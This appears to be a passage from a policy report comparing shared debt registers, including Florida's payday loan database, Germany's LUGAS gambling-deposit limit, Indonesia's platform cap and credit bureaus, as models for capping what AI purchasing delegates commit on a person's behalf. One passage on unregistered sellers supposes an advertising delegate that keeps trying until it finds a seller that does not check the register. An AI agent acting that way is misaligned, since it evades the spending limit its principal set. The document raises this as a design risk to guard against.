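*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes solving the problem through company law. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties everything an AI system does to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. Thick identity is much harder to establish because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, but adding up a principal's commitments requires only thin identity.

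Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, and its human owners would have to disclose who they are. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would have a unique number and would prove its identity with a digital certificate in every transaction. The other party would check the certificate against a national public registry, which Arbel and colleagues expect to take milliseconds. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way.

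If the studio owner ran all three delegates through one A-corp, the hotel, the printer and the advertising seller would all see the same number. That would solve the matching problem in her case, but it would not add up her commitments. The A-corp could give each delegate a digital permit with its own spending limit, and the registry could let sellers confirm it. Three $600 permits would all be valid, just as her three original caps were, unless something also kept a running total.

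The proposal might also protect her through limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour. An owner would normally lose no more than her stake in the A-corp. If she put $1,000 into one, it could still sign $1,540 worth of contracts, and a seller might go unpaid, but her other savings would be safe. Sellers would then have more reason to check what the A-corp already owed, or to ask for payment in advance. Courts could still make her pay if she had given it far too little money for its business or mixed its funds with her own.

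A dishonest borrower could set up ten A-corps and send one to each of ten lenders. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage people from creating too many. That cost would deter someone who stood to gain $50, but perhaps not someone seeking $100,000 in loans. The lenders could look up each A-corp's owner and find that the same person owned all ten, provided the registry had verified her identity and recorded it consistently. If the registry accepted a social security number for one A-corp and an employer number for another, it would repeat the SBA's mistake.

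### One number for everything

A single identifier for each principal would have closed the gap that caused 87 percent of the SBA's duplicate numbers. It would also make people easy to track. If the studio owner's delegates presented the same number to a hotel, a clinic and a political group, anyone who obtained two of their customer lists could find her on both. If the registry of owners were public, they could then look up her name. Even people who never overspent would be exposed to this tracking in every transaction.

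Public blockchains show that the worry is realistic. Xiong and colleagues could group thousands of reviewers by where their money came from because anyone can read the payment records. They were looking for manipulation, but a stalker or an advertiser could use the same records.

The best defence of Arbel and colleagues' certificate is that accountability needs some link to a real person, since someone harmed by an anonymous agent has nobody to sue. Banks already have to establish who their customers are, but they do not normally give a customer's identity number to every shop where she spends money. The certificate would go to every counterparty, and most counterparties only need to know whether they will be paid.

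She could make herself harder to track by using one A-corp for work, another for medical matters and a third for politics. But the three would also be harder to match to one person, so her spending limit would again apply to each separately. One way to keep both her privacy and a single limit is for the shared record to link the three while each seller sees a different identifying number. The record's operator could then track her wherever she used them, so it matters who runs the record and whether the operator can answer queries without learning whom they concern.

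How much privacy is worth giving up for a stronger identifier depends on whom the identifier is meant to protect. The random code the studio owner made up for the trade fair reveals nothing about the rest of her life, and she can discard it afterwards. It is enough if the only danger is that she accidentally overspends. A lender about to advance $10,000 has a better reason to ask for a verified identity, because it has to find the loans of borrowers who don't want to be recognised.

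## Registers that must be consulted before a commitment

A lender can choose whether to check a borrower's credit report, and can still make a loan if the report shows three others. But a payday lender in Florida must query a state database before every loan. The database shows whether the customer is eligible, and if she isn't, the lender may not lend to her, even if it is sure she would repay.

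A prior check is a query to a shared record that a provider must get answered before it may make a commitment. A register is a shared record that can forbid a commitment in this way. The American E-Tran system was meant to work as a register, because lenders needed a loan number from it. Britain's Cifas database was closer to a report, since it showed lenders possible duplicates and left them to investigate. Florida set up its database under a 2001 law, and its records cover many years of lending.

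### A payday loan in Florida

A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower repays from their next wage. The borrower gives the lender a cheque for the loan and the fee, and the lender holds it until payday. Florida Statutes' *Requirements for deferred presentment transactions* (2018) limits an ordinary payday loan to $500 and 31 days. It bars lenders from lending to anyone who already has a payday loan from any provider, or whose last one ended less than 24 hours ago.

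Suppose a borrower asks for $400. Florida Administrative Code's *Database Transaction Requirements* sets out what happens next:

1. An employee searches the database for her social security number, or for an alien registration number or individual taxpayer number.
2. The database answers that she is eligible or ineligible.
3. If she is eligible, the employee enters her details and those of the loan.
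4. The database repeats the check. If she is still eligible, it records the loan as open and issues an authorisation number.
5. The lender puts the number on the loan agreement and pays her the money.
6. When she repays, the lender must immediately close the loan in the database, with the date and time. She becomes eligible again 24 hours later.

The second check catches any loan that another lender registered while the employee was typing. If the database handles one registration at a time, this check works like the reservation that kept the studio owner's total at $970.

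The lender learns very little about the borrower's other debts. Under Florida Statutes' *Database for deferred presentment providers; public records exemption*, it can see its own entries and whether the borrower is eligible. A refusal comes with a printed reason, so the lender may find out that she has a loan elsewhere, but not how much she owes or to whom. A credit report would show far more. A register for AI delegates could similarly approve the $450 printing order without showing the printing vendor what the hotel cost.

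Florida's database can return such a short answer because the state's rule is simple and does not depend on the borrower's income. The rule therefore excludes some people who could easily repay three loans and allows lending to others who cannot afford one.

#### Late closures, disputes and outages

An entry that stays open too long blocks a borrower who has already repaid. A lender could gain from leaving it open, because rivals would have to refuse her, while the lender could close the entry when she came back. Florida requires lenders to close entries immediately. If a lender has recorded depositing the borrower's cheque and does not report within 14 days that it bounced, the database closes the loan automatically, according to the Florida Administrative Register. The state also releases open entries when a lender goes out of business without reporting it.

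A borrower who thinks she was wrongly refused a loan can call the company that runs the database. Under Florida Administrative Code's *Database Dispute Resolution for Customers* (2002), only the borrower can make this inquiry, and the company then asks her and the lender for any information it needs. The rule sets no deadline, which matters to someone who needs the money that day. The lender has legal protection if it relies on a wrong answer from the database.

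The database can also fail altogether. Florida Administrative Code's *Deferred Presentment Database Availability* then requires lenders to telephone for a temporary authorisation number. If that is impossible too, the regulator can give them written permission to lend anyway, or let the database company give it. Lenders normally have 24 hours after the system returns to register those loans. During such an outage, a borrower could take loans from several lenders.

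The alternative would be to refuse everyone until the system came back. Florida's choice may be reasonable when borrowers have to apply for each loan, since few people could visit many lenders in an hour. But delegates that complete a purchase every 2 seconds could make 1,800 purchases in an hour if there were enough sellers, so stopping them during an outage would be much safer.

### Real-time access in Illinois

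The Illinois Administrative Code's *Certified Database/Commercially Reasonable Method of Verification* also requires a central database that lenders can consult in real time. Before making a loan, the lender enters the borrower's identification number and gross monthly income, which makes an income-based limit possible.

In Florida, a lender needs an authorisation number before it pays out a loan, but in Illinois it has until the end of the same day to enter the loan's details. An Illinois borrower could therefore pass the eligibility check at several lenders in one afternoon if none of them had entered its loan yet. The software may prevent this by recording loans sooner, but the wording of the Illinois rule allows it.

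Illinois may also certify competing databases, but each new one has to connect to the others so that a lender can still check a borrower's eligibility in one place. Otherwise, a lender could check one database and miss an open loan recorded in another.

### One loan at a time, many loans a year

Florida's rule limits how many payday loans a person can have at once but not how many they take out in a year, and the evidence on the two is very different.

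*Evaluating Options For The Regulation Of Payday Loans* (Anderson and Jackson, 2018) used records from the company that ran the payday loan databases in Florida, Illinois and Oklahoma. In all three states, the databases refused close to 20 percent of applications. This figure doesn't show how many borrowers were trying to stack loans, because one person can apply several times and some refusals were for applying too soon after repaying.

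Oklahoma allowed two loans at once, so its figures give a better idea of how many people want a second. About 24 percent of its borrowers reached that limit at some point in a year. In March 2009, borrowers with two loans owed $798 on average, compared with $380 for those with one. A rule like Florida's would have affected that 24 percent and might have halved their peak payday debt.

Lenders would not have gained much from it. In the year to August 2006, losses on loans came to 22.8 percent of fees in Oklahoma and 19.7 percent in Florida. In the year to May 2009, the figures were 17.5 and 17.4 percent. The two states differ in other ways, and lenders' losses don't show whether a borrower missed the rent to repay a loan. Still, the figures fit the evidence that a second small BNPL loan may do lenders little harm.

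#### Borrowing again the next day

Many payday borrowers in Florida took a new loan soon after repaying the last one. Between June 2008 and May 2009, 24 percent of all payday borrowers in the state took at least 13 loans, and they accounted for 52 percent of its payday lending. Only 15 percent took a single loan.

The Center for Responsible Lending, a group that campaigns against high-cost loans, argued that the law had failed for this reason. Its report *Perfect Storm* (Coleman and Davis, 2016) examined ten years of reports from Florida's database. In the year to May 2015, 83 percent of loans went to people who took seven or more, and this share had stayed between 81 and 85 percent throughout. Borrowers took 88 percent of repeat loans before their next two-week paycheque. Florida also gives borrowers 60 extra days to repay at no charge if they get credit counselling, but they used this option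 for fewer than one loan in 200.

A borrower can stay in debt almost all year without breaking the one-loan rule. If she repays each 14-day loan on time and borrows again a day later, she can take 24 loans in 360 days. The average loan in 2015 was $399 and its fees were $42.73. At that rate she would pay about $1,026 in fees, although she never owed more than one loan and its fee at a time.

Lenders describe Florida's law as model regulation, according to Coleman and Davis, and say repeat loans help people through separate emergencies. The 88 percent figure makes that hard to believe as a general explanation. A borrower who needs another loan within two weeks has probably run short because she repaid the last one, though the database does not record borrowers' reasons for borrowing.

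The state's best defence is that it promised something narrower. Florida Statutes' *Legislative intent; report* lists monitoring the loans, preventing rollovers and regulating fees. A rollover is an extension for which the borrower pays another fee, and the database prevents those. But repaying a loan and taking another a day later costs the borrower about the same. The law's sponsor had also promised more, saying he wanted to stop people "falling into this insidious downward spiral of debt."

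Anderson and Jackson concluded that heavy repeat borrowing seemed unrelated to differences in the three states' rules. Their Illinois figures don't fit this well, since only 13 percent of borrowers there took more than 13 loans, about half the share in the other two states, even though the Illinois count covered almost three years and the others covered one. Illinois required a week between loans and barred new loans to anyone who had been in payday debt for 45 days. These rules may have helped, but other differences between the states could also explain the gap. A single-lender study that Anderson and Jackson cite found that longer waits and limits on the number of loans reduced repeat borrowing only modestly.

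The same problem would affect the studio owner. Suppose a register keeps her total unpaid commitments below $1,000. Her travel delegate books the $520 hotel and pays immediately, so the register closes the entry. The printing delegate then pays for $450 of printing, and the advertising delegate pays $570 in advance. She has never owed more than $570, but she has spent $1,540. To enforce her budget, the register would have to keep counting each purchase after she has paid for it.

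#### The federal register that never started

Coleman and Davis wanted to stop lenders from keeping people in short-term debt for more than 90 days in any 12 months. That would allow six 14-day loans a year. The CFPB's payday lending rule of October 2017 included a similar limit for loans made without fully assessing whether the borrower could repay.

Lenders would have checked the borrower's history through "registered information systems", private companies registered with the CFPB. Each lender would have reported its loans to every registered system and obtained a report from at least one before lending. Because every system would have received reports from all lenders, a lender could have relied on any one of them. The Illinois rule would have a similar effect by connecting its databases. The lender would have had to apply the limits itself, using the report.

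The CFPB revoked these requirements in July 2020, before lenders had to comply with them. There are therefore no results to compare with Florida's.

### Germany's limit on gambling deposits

The closest precedent for the studio owner is Germany's limit on online gambling deposits. A person can deposit at most €1,000 a month across all licensed operators combined. The limit protects the player from her own total spending, whereas a credit bureau mainly protects lenders.

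A central system called LUGAS monitors the deposits. In 2025 it processed data from more than 60 operators and about five million players, according to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026). If a player has deposited €700 with one operator, she can deposit only €300 with all the others combined until the next calendar month. Deposits still count after she has lost the money, so finishing one game and starting another does not increase the amount she can deposit.

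German law requires licensed gambling operators to apply the limit, even though many of them would earn more if the player spent more. That gives them even less reason than a paid merchant to refuse money.

Operators have an incentive to seek exceptions to the €1,000 limit because they receive the extra deposits. An operator can apply for a customer to deposit up to €10,000 a month if it documents where her money comes from. The trade blog MGT gives a maximum of €30,000 in exceptional cases and reports that courts are considering how operators must prove that a player can afford a higher limit. SBC News (2025) describes an accusation by the journalism group Investigate Europe that German states secretly let operators use weaker financial checks to raise customers' limits above €1,000.

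The studio owner should likewise be able to raise her own $1,000 limit, but a vendor that earns commission on her purchases should not be able to raise it for her. Germany requires proof of means because a player in trouble may want a higher limit that would hurt them. The studio owner wants to prevent purchases she did not intend, so her own confirmation could be enough.

A register can also allow looser rules for some people. Since July 2026, German operators have been able to accept online slot stakes of up to €5 instead of €1, but they must first check the customer through LUGAS and confirm that she has never been on the national self-exclusion list for problem gambling. Without a shared record, the regulator would have had to set one stake limit for everybody.

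It is much less clear how much the deposit limit reduces harm. The number of players and operators shows that a country can run such a system on a large scale, but not whether players lose less. The regulator plans to start expanding its analysis of LUGAS data in 2027 to evaluate the results of its rules.

### Counting lenders in Indonesia

Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, requires each online lending platform to ensure that a borrower receives loans through no more than three platforms, including itself. OJK wanted to stop people borrowing from one platform to repay another. The current rule is in OJK's *Penyelenggaraan Layanan Pendanaan Bersama Berbasis Teknologi Informasi* (2025), a circular that took effect on 31 July 2025. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Indonesia Financial Services Authority introduces implementing regulation on peer-to-peer lending business* explains that the limit also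 appeared in the 2023 circular.

Counting the platforms a person owes money to is easier than adding up the debts, but it is a poor measure of risk. A platform may lend one person up to Rp 2 billion, or about $120,000. Someone could borrow that much from each of three platforms and stay within the three-platform limit, yet a fourth platform would have to refuse a person who owed $20 to each of three others.

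Indonesia therefore has a second limit for consumer loans. A borrower's repayments to all lenders, including banks and pawnbrokers, may not exceed 30 percent of her income, down from 40 percent in 2025. This limit is a much better measure of whether she can repay, but to apply it a platform needs proof of her income and information about every other debt.

The circular makes each platform responsible for applying these limits and lets it use data from outside sources. Under a 2026 regulation, platforms must send their loan data to OJK and to the industry's Fintech Data Center. This is looser than Florida's system, where a lender cannot pay out a loan without a number from the database. If two platforms approve a borrower at the same moment, each could count itself as her third lender, and she would end up with four.

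Loans more than 90 days overdue rose from 2.77 percent of the total in March 2025 to 4.52 percent in March 2026, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The three-platform limit did not prevent the increase, but the figures don't show whether the limit helped. Defaults might have risen further without it. The tighter rules could also have caused some defaults by stopping borrowers from taking new loans to repay old ones.

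The table compares what would happen if rules like these applied to the studio's hotel, printing and advertising, in that order. It assumes that each vendor counts as one lender or operator, and that a register counts the full price when the delegate signs.

| Rule | What it counts | When room opens up again | Result for the studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Open loans, with a maximum of one | 24 hours after repayment | Only the hotel passes until she has paid for it, whatever the prices |
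| Germany | Money deposited during the month, here capped at $1,000 | The next calendar month | The hotel and printing pass, for a total of $970 |
| Indonesia's platform limit | Platforms used, with a maximum of three | Presumably when the borrower has repaid one platform | All three pass, for a total of $1,540 |

Only the German rule does what she wants, and even that would fail if the three deals fell in different months. She would need the count to run until the trade fair was over.

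### Commitments outside the register

A register's total includes only the commitments recorded in it. Its coverage, the share of relevant commitments it contains, depends on which firms and products the law includes.

In Florida, only licensed payday lenders that have declared their business to the state can use the database. Florida Administrative Code's *Database Access* requires the database's operator to cut off a lender whose registration lapses. An unlicensed online lender doesn't check the database or record its loans there, so someone who owes it $1,000 still appears eligible for another loan. Debts that the law does not treat as payday loans, such as credit card balances and bank overdrafts, are also missing from the database.

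New products can also become available before the register includes them. The 2018 Florida law covered payday loans of up to $1,000 repaid in instalments. Until the database included these loans, lenders could rely on a signed statement that the borrower had no others, which would not stop a borrower willing to lie.

People who cannot get one kind of loan sometimes turn to another. Anderson and Jackson cite a study of Oregon, where restrictions on payday loans led former borrowers to overdraw their bank accounts and pay bills late. They also cite evidence that people in Georgia and North Carolina bounced more cheques after those states banned payday lending. But these measures restricted or removed payday loans for everyone. A Florida borrower whom the database blocks already has a loan, and can usually get another a day after repaying it, so she has less reason to look elsewhere. Licensed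 lending in Florida grew from 4.6 million loans in 2005 to 7.9 million in 2015, so the one-loan rule did not drive most customers away, though some may also have borrowed from unlicensed lenders.

In Germany the concern is that players who want to gamble more than the limit allows may move to unlicensed sites. Critics of the regulator claim that licensed operators now have less than half of the online gambling market. If they are right, most online gambling is outside the deposit limit. But many of the critics represent gambling companies that want looser rules, and the limit is only one of several restrictions that could send players elsewhere. LUGAS cannot settle the argument because it receives no data from unlicensed sites. It could show that a player stopped depositing with licensed operators after reaching €1,000, but she might still be gambling on a site it doesn't cover.

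The evidence from Indonesia is weaker. *OJK shuts down 951 lenders, warns of digital fraud* (Karyza, 2026) reported the closures in May 2026. If these were mostly unlicensed lenders, as the fraud warning suggests, people who had reached the three-platform limit had many other places to borrow. The number of closures doesn't show how many of those people borrowed from unlicensed lenders.

Average coverage can therefore be misleading. Suppose a register contains 95 percent of all loans, but the missing 5 percent went mostly to people whom lenders had refused after checking it. The register would be nearly complete for borrowers who were never close to the limit, but much less complete for the people it was meant to restrain.

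The studio owner does not want to get round her own limit, so she would not look for an unregistered seller. Her advertising delegate might, if its vendor had built it to keep trying until it found a deal. If only some sellers checked the register, a delegate refused by one of them could go to another that did not check.

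## Who reports, who can look and what goes wrong

Florida law requires payday lenders to report their loans. Most credit bureaus had to attract lenders without such a law, even though a lender that shares its records helps its rivals find its best customers.

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models when lenders would share information anyway. In the model, as summarised in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 1999), each bank knows which local residents are good risks but nothing about people who have just moved to the area. If the banks exchange records, they can all lend safely to newcomers, but each gives up its advantage with its own residents.

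Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 100 are newcomers. If it exchanged records with other banks, it would avoid an average of $300 in bad loans per newcomer, or $30,000 in total. But rivals could identify its best existing customers, and to keep them it would have to cut its charges to the other 900 borrowers by an average of $20 each, which would cost $18,000. The bank would therefore gain $12,000 by sharing. If only 50 of the 1,000 were newcomers, it would save $15,000 and lose $19,000, so it would keep its records to itself.

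The model therefore predicts that lenders will share more information where borrowers move often and differ widely, where the credit market is large, and where technology makes sharing cheap. They will share less where they fear new competitors.

### Only those who report may look

Each lender would still prefer to read its rivals' records without supplying its own. Credit bureaus deal with this through reciprocity, meaning only lenders that report may see other lenders' records. Jappelli and Pagano found that bureaus always threatened some penalty for failing to report, from fines to expulsion. But a big enough customer could escape the rule. American Express once refused to share its records, and the bureaus kept selling it reports because it bought so many.

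PayNet, an American credit bureau founded in 2001, enforced reciprocity more strictly. It covers loans and leases for business equipment such as trucks and copiers. A new member had to share all its past, present and future contracts, and PayNet collected the data directly from the member's computer systems and audited it. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) studies 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the market.

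As membership grew, borrowers switched lenders more often. Lenders that had not yet joined lost borrowers and market share, which pushed them to join too. The earliest members were mostly large lenders that relied on statistical models. These lenders had less to lose because their customers already switched often, and they wanted to enter markets where borrowers rarely switched and outsiders knew little about them. This fits the 1993 model well, but the data include only lenders that eventually joined, so they cannot show how many stayed out and did well.

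### Why large firms hold out

Unlike PayNet's members, large credit card companies began sharing less data. The CFPB's *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data* says they stopped reporting how much each customer paid every month. One company stopped first and others soon followed. The share of reported card accounts that included this figure fell from 88 percent in late 2013 to 40 percent by 2015.

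The CFPB concluded that the companies wanted to make it harder for competitors to offer better terms to their more profitable and less risky customers. American Banker's *CFPB hammers big card issuers for 'suppressing' credit reporting data* reports that the companies cited cost, "proprietary interests" and the fact that reporting is voluntary. One said it had stopped because reporting put it at a disadvantage once others had stopped. Each departure made reporting less attractive to the remaining card companies, whereas at PayNet each new member gave those outside more reason to join.

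A lender can add up a borrower's card debts without knowing how much the borrower paid last month, so the missing payment figure matters less for stacking than for competition. Similarly, a vendor might agree to report the $520 hotel booking but not which hotel it was.

Australia's largest banks were also slow to share credit data. The law had allowed lenders to share fuller credit records since early 2014, but BIIA's *Banks Are Quiet on Progress of Move to Comprehensive Credit Reporting* later found that none of the major banks was sharing them publicly. National Australia Bank was sending data to a bureau, but in a private mode that other lenders could not use. The banks were speeding up, though, because the government had threatened to make sharing compulsory.

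Large banks had to report half of their consumer credit accounts from the end of September 2021 and all of them a year later. In *Mandatory CCR is here* (2021), the law firm Allens predicted little change because most of the banking sector had already adopted the system. The threat of a law may therefore have done more to spread the system than the law itself. The Australian Treasury's *Review of Australia's Credit Reporting Framework* (2024) credited both the wider reporting rules and the mandate with helping to establish the use of shared records.

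Bennardo, Pagano and Piccolo (2008) argue in *Multiple-Bank Lending, Creditor Rights and Information Sharing* that customer loyalty gives lenders another reason not to share information about borrowers' debts. If borrowers stay with their bank when a rival only matches its rate, the bank gains nothing by revealing what they owe, because the rival could then safely undercut it. If borrowers choose freely between equal offers and slightly prefer banks that share, the banks share. In the first case, they argue, governments may have good reason to require sharing.

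### What happens when lenders can see the total

In Pagano and Jappelli's 1993 model, lenders share information about what kind of borrower someone is. Bennardo and colleagues model lenders who can also see how much a borrower already owes. They predict fewer defaults and lower interest rates in markets where lending continues, because a bank can refuse someone who already has a loan and expect other banks to do the same.

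But the record can also help a lender that profits at another lender's expense. Suppose a borrower owes a first lender $10,000, and a second lender is considering lending another $10,000 for a wasteful expansion. After the expansion, the borrower's assets will be worth either $32,000 or nothing, with equal chances, and the first lender must be paid first. If the second lender demands $21,000 in repayment, it will receive that half the time, or $10,500 on average, for an average profit of $500. The first lender will now recover its money only half the time. If the assets were instead certain to be worth their average of $16,000, only $6,000 would remain for the second lender, and it would refuse to lend.

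Without a shared record, the second lender has to worry that someone else has already made the same bet, which would leave it at most $1,000 even in the good outcome. A record that shows only one earlier loan removes this worry. In Bennardo and colleagues' model, such second loans can make ordinary loans so unprofitable that the market freezes, but only where collateral values are very uncertain and the law protects lenders poorly.

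They point to Argentina, which extended its credit register to smaller loans in 1998. Lending then fell and defaults rose among firms that borrowed from several lenders. An economic crisis was approaching, so the case is only suggestive. In Guatemala, an experiment with a small-business lender found that using a credit bureau increased lending without increasing defaults. The freeze looks more like a danger for fragile markets than a general reason to keep debts hidden. Bennardo and colleagues also find that the freeze disappears if lenders can monitor later borrowing and enforce contracts that demand early repayment when a borrower's total debt passes a limit.

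#### A new card as a recommendation

A visible loan can also make other lenders more willing to lend. *Building Credit Histories* (Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones, 2026), a preliminary paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, uses TransUnion records on one million people from 2014 to 2017. Half were new borrowers, whose oldest account was at most six months old.

The table shows how much the limits on people's existing credit cards grew between 2014 and 2015.

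| Borrowers | Opened another card | Did not open another card |
|---|---|---|
| New | 142.6% | 22.6% |
| Established | 5.8% | −2.6% |

For new borrowers, the increase came almost exactly when the new card appeared in their files, before they could have built a record of repaying it. Kovrijnykh and colleagues explain this by lenders having different private information about a borrower, so that when one lender approves a card, others take the approval as a sign that it knows something good about them.

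People who seek another card may also ask their existing lender for a higher limit, and a card company may raise a limit to keep its customer from using a rival's card. The researchers could not rule out either explanation, but they found that the pattern remained among people who had plenty of unused credit, which makes the first less likely.

People who opened another card were more likely to fall behind on payments later. Among them, those with higher limits on the new card were less likely to fall behind, probably because lenders gave the highest limits to the safest people. In the researchers' model, safe borrowers sometimes borrow too much to prove that they are safe, and borrowers as a group can be worse off because lenders can see their loans.

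The earlier study of lending to firms found the opposite reaction, so the effect of a shared record depends on what lenders infer from it. If a printer sees that another supplier has given her studio 30 days to pay, it may offer the same terms because the other supplier trusted her. A record meant to limit her to $1,000 could therefore bring her more credit.

### What an AI vendor would gain and reveal

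The studio owner's travel vendor has less reason to report than a lender, because her overspending costs it nothing. Reporting would mainly let it sell a feature she wants, a spending limit that works across vendors, and might also reduce complaints and cancelled deals. If the law made vendors pay for commitments beyond a customer's total limit, their reason to report would be much closer to a lender's.

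A reported entry for the hotel could show other vendors which city she was visiting, when, and how much she was willing to pay. A rival travel vendor could use this to approach her before her next trip. Over a year, the entries would also show which of the first vendor's customers spent the most.

The largest vendors would probably gain least from a shared record, because a vendor that handles 90 percent of someone's commitments can keep a fairly good total by itself. Yet the record would be nearly useless without that vendor. Customers may also find it hard to leave a vendor whose delegate has learned their preferences. In Bennardo and colleagues' model, that kind of loyalty led banks to keep their records secret.

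Reciprocity could push vendors to report, but it could also hurt the studio owner. Suppose her advertising vendor refuses to report, so the record's operator doesn't let it look. After the hotel and printing deals, the vendor's delegate can't see the $970 she has already committed, and it signs the $570 contract. If the operator had let it look, the delegate could have stopped. But if the advertising delegate had acted first without reporting, the other two would have gone ahead, and the total would still have been $1,540. Letting a vendor look without reporting therefore sometimes helps her, but if every vendor did so, the record would be empty.

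#### Refusing unregistered agents

Counterparties could try to force vendors to take part. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations should admit only AI agents whose registration links them to a legally responsible person. The paper promotes its own registry design, so it is not a neutral source. Registration alone would not add up the studio owner's commitments.

A merchant that turned away unregistered agents early would mostly hurt itself. If only 20 percent of the agents that visit a shop are registered, the shop loses 80 percent of its agent sales by refusing the rest, and a competitor can take them. Once 95 percent are registered, it loses only 5 percent, but by then few agents are left to register.

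A few very large merchants or payment companies could be the first to make demands of vendors, because vendors need their business. They might want registration to know whom to pursue in a dispute, but they have little reason to insist on a record of the customer's total commitments. Lenders have a much stronger reason. A lender that might lose $10,000 to a business also applying to nine other lenders could sensibly refuse any delegate whose vendor did not report loan applications.

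Reid and colleagues warn more generally that there are some gaps in coordination that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Overspending by a principal who can afford the purchases may be one of them. A record of the loans that delegates seek seems much more likely to be set up voluntarily.

### Errors, breaches and sales leads

Jappelli and Pagano reproduced a sample Australian credit file with a note that the debts listed may since have been paid or may be in dispute. In the main American study of accuracy, which the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people checked their reports from the three nationwide bureaus. About one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in 20 had a correction that raised their credit score enough that they might have got cheaper credit. In 2021, 34 percent of nearly 6,000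 volunteers who checked their reports for the magazine Consumer Reports found an error. But people who suspect a mistake may be more likely to volunteer, and many of the errors concerned personal details such as addresses rather than debts.

American credit bureaus generally have 30 days to investigate a disputed entry, which would be far too slow for delegates. Suppose the studio owner cancels her $520 hotel but the entry stays in the record, along with $450 for printing. She then finds another room for $500. Her true total would be $950, but the record would show $1,470 and block the booking, and the correction might not come until after the trade fair.

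If the record exists only to protect her, she could correct it herself. Lenders could not let borrowers do this with credit records, because a dishonest borrower would delete real loans. They need someone independent to check each correction, with a deadline short enough to help an honest borrower.

A central record also attracts thieves. In 2017, attackers stole the personal details of about 147 million people from Equifax, including many social security numbers. A breach of a commitments record could also reveal where people planned to be. The operator can reduce the damage by storing less and deleting entries sooner. The operator needs the amounts until the fair is over to enforce the studio owner's limit, but it doesn't need the name of the hotel.

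#### Legitimate users who misuse the record

Some firms with permission to see credit records also cause harm. Merchant cash advance firms, for example, used loan databases to find indebted customers. American credit bureaus have also sold competing lenders "trigger leads", the names of people who have just applied for a mortgage. The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in March 2026, limits this trade mostly to lenders that have the applicant's consent or already do business with them.

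PayNet has tried to prevent such searches. According to Liberti and colleagues, members must buy reports one at a time, for applicants or existing clients, and cannot download files in bulk or search them by industry or location. The reports omit lenders' names. PayNet also hides members' queries from one another, so a lender cannot learn that a rival has just checked one of its customers. That protects the customer from a sales call but also hides a possible sign of stacking.

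AI vendors would face the same temptation. An advertising vendor that could see the studio owner had committed $520 of her $1,000 would know she had $480 left, and might design a $480 package for her.

### Depending on one operator

Pagano and Jappelli described a credit bureau as a natural monopoly, because each lender that joins makes the record more useful to the others. Lenders therefore tend to join the same bureau, which can become hard to replace.

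The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a trade body for consumer lenders, has accused the operator of the payday loan databases, Veritec Solutions, of abusing its position. According to AFSA's *June Whitepaper Covers Payday Lending Databases* (2021), Veritec ran every state's database and was also the main advocate for creating more. AFSA saw a conflict of interest because some state laws let the operator charge fees. It also alleged that Veritec indirectly promoted payday lending because a larger market meant more business for the company.

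AFSA opposes extending the databases to traditional instalment loans, but it has an interest in the matter because the extension would impose costs on lenders of the kind it represents. It argues that the databases would add no protection because these lenders already report to credit bureaus. This is unconvincing because a credit bureau record updated monthly can miss a loan made the same morning, while a database that lenders must update immediately would show it.

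The conflict of interest is still plausible. A company that earns a fee for each loan it checks gains when people borrow more often, even if each check is accurate. It also gains when lawmakers extend the database to more products, whether or not borrowers benefit. But its lobbying doesn't show that the databases fail, and a single company running them all is roughly what Pagano and Jappelli would expect.

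The operator of a record for AI delegates could have a worse conflict of interest if it also sold delegates. It would see who its rivals' customers were and could delay their requests while approving those of its own customers. Charging a flat fee and banning the operator from competing with the record's users would remove some of the temptation.

### A list, a total or a yes

Much of the harm from legitimate users depends on how much of the record they can see. Suppose the studio owner has committed $520 to the hotel, and her printing delegate asks about the $450 order. The delegate could get one of three answers from the record.

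| Answer | What the printing vendor learns | Who applies the limit | How the vendor could misuse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every commitment | A hotel booking for $520, with its date and terms | The vendor, if it knows the limit | It can infer her plans and sell to her |
| The total | $520 committed | The vendor, if it knows the limit | It can work out how much she has left |
| Whether the order fits | Yes | The record's operator | It can find the total by asking repeatedly |

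A lender may need one of the first two, because it has its own rules and has to price the loan. With a list, it can tell a mortgage from five new loans taken out that morning. The studio owner's vendors need only the third, because she has already set the limit.

Selective disclosure makes the third answer possible without revealing the rest of the record. It lets someone prove one fact from a document while hiding the others, such as proving that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. In the simplest version, the operator checks the record and signs a statement that a $450 order fits. The vendor can verify the signature without seeing the $520, but the operator still sees the whole record.

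Cryptography can also hide the amounts from the operator. Each vendor enters its amount in a sealed form that nobody can read without a secret key. Some kinds of seal let anyone combine the sealed forms of $520 and $450 into a sealed form of $970 without opening them. The studio owner's software, which has the amounts, can then produce a proof, called a range proof, that the sealed total is no more than $1,000. The vendor can check the proof without learning the total.

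These proofs cover only the commitments in the record, so they cannot show that a vendor has failed to report one. Even with these proofs, the record still has to reserve the money before a delegate signs.

#### Finding the total by asking repeatedly

Someone who may ask many yes-or-no questions can still work out the hidden amount. Suppose the studio owner has $480 left of her $1,000, and a vendor wants to find out that figure. It asks whether a $500 purchase would fit and is told no, then asks about $250 and $375 and is told yes both times. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Ten questions are enough to find the exact figure, because there are 1,001 whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $1,000 and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

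If the vendor also knows that her limit is $1,000, it can work out that she has committed $520. If it repeats the questions the next day and finds $30 left, it learns that she has committed another $450. Where everyone has the same limit, such as Germany's standard €1,000 a month for gambling deposits, anyone who found out how much a player could still deposit would also know how much she had already deposited.

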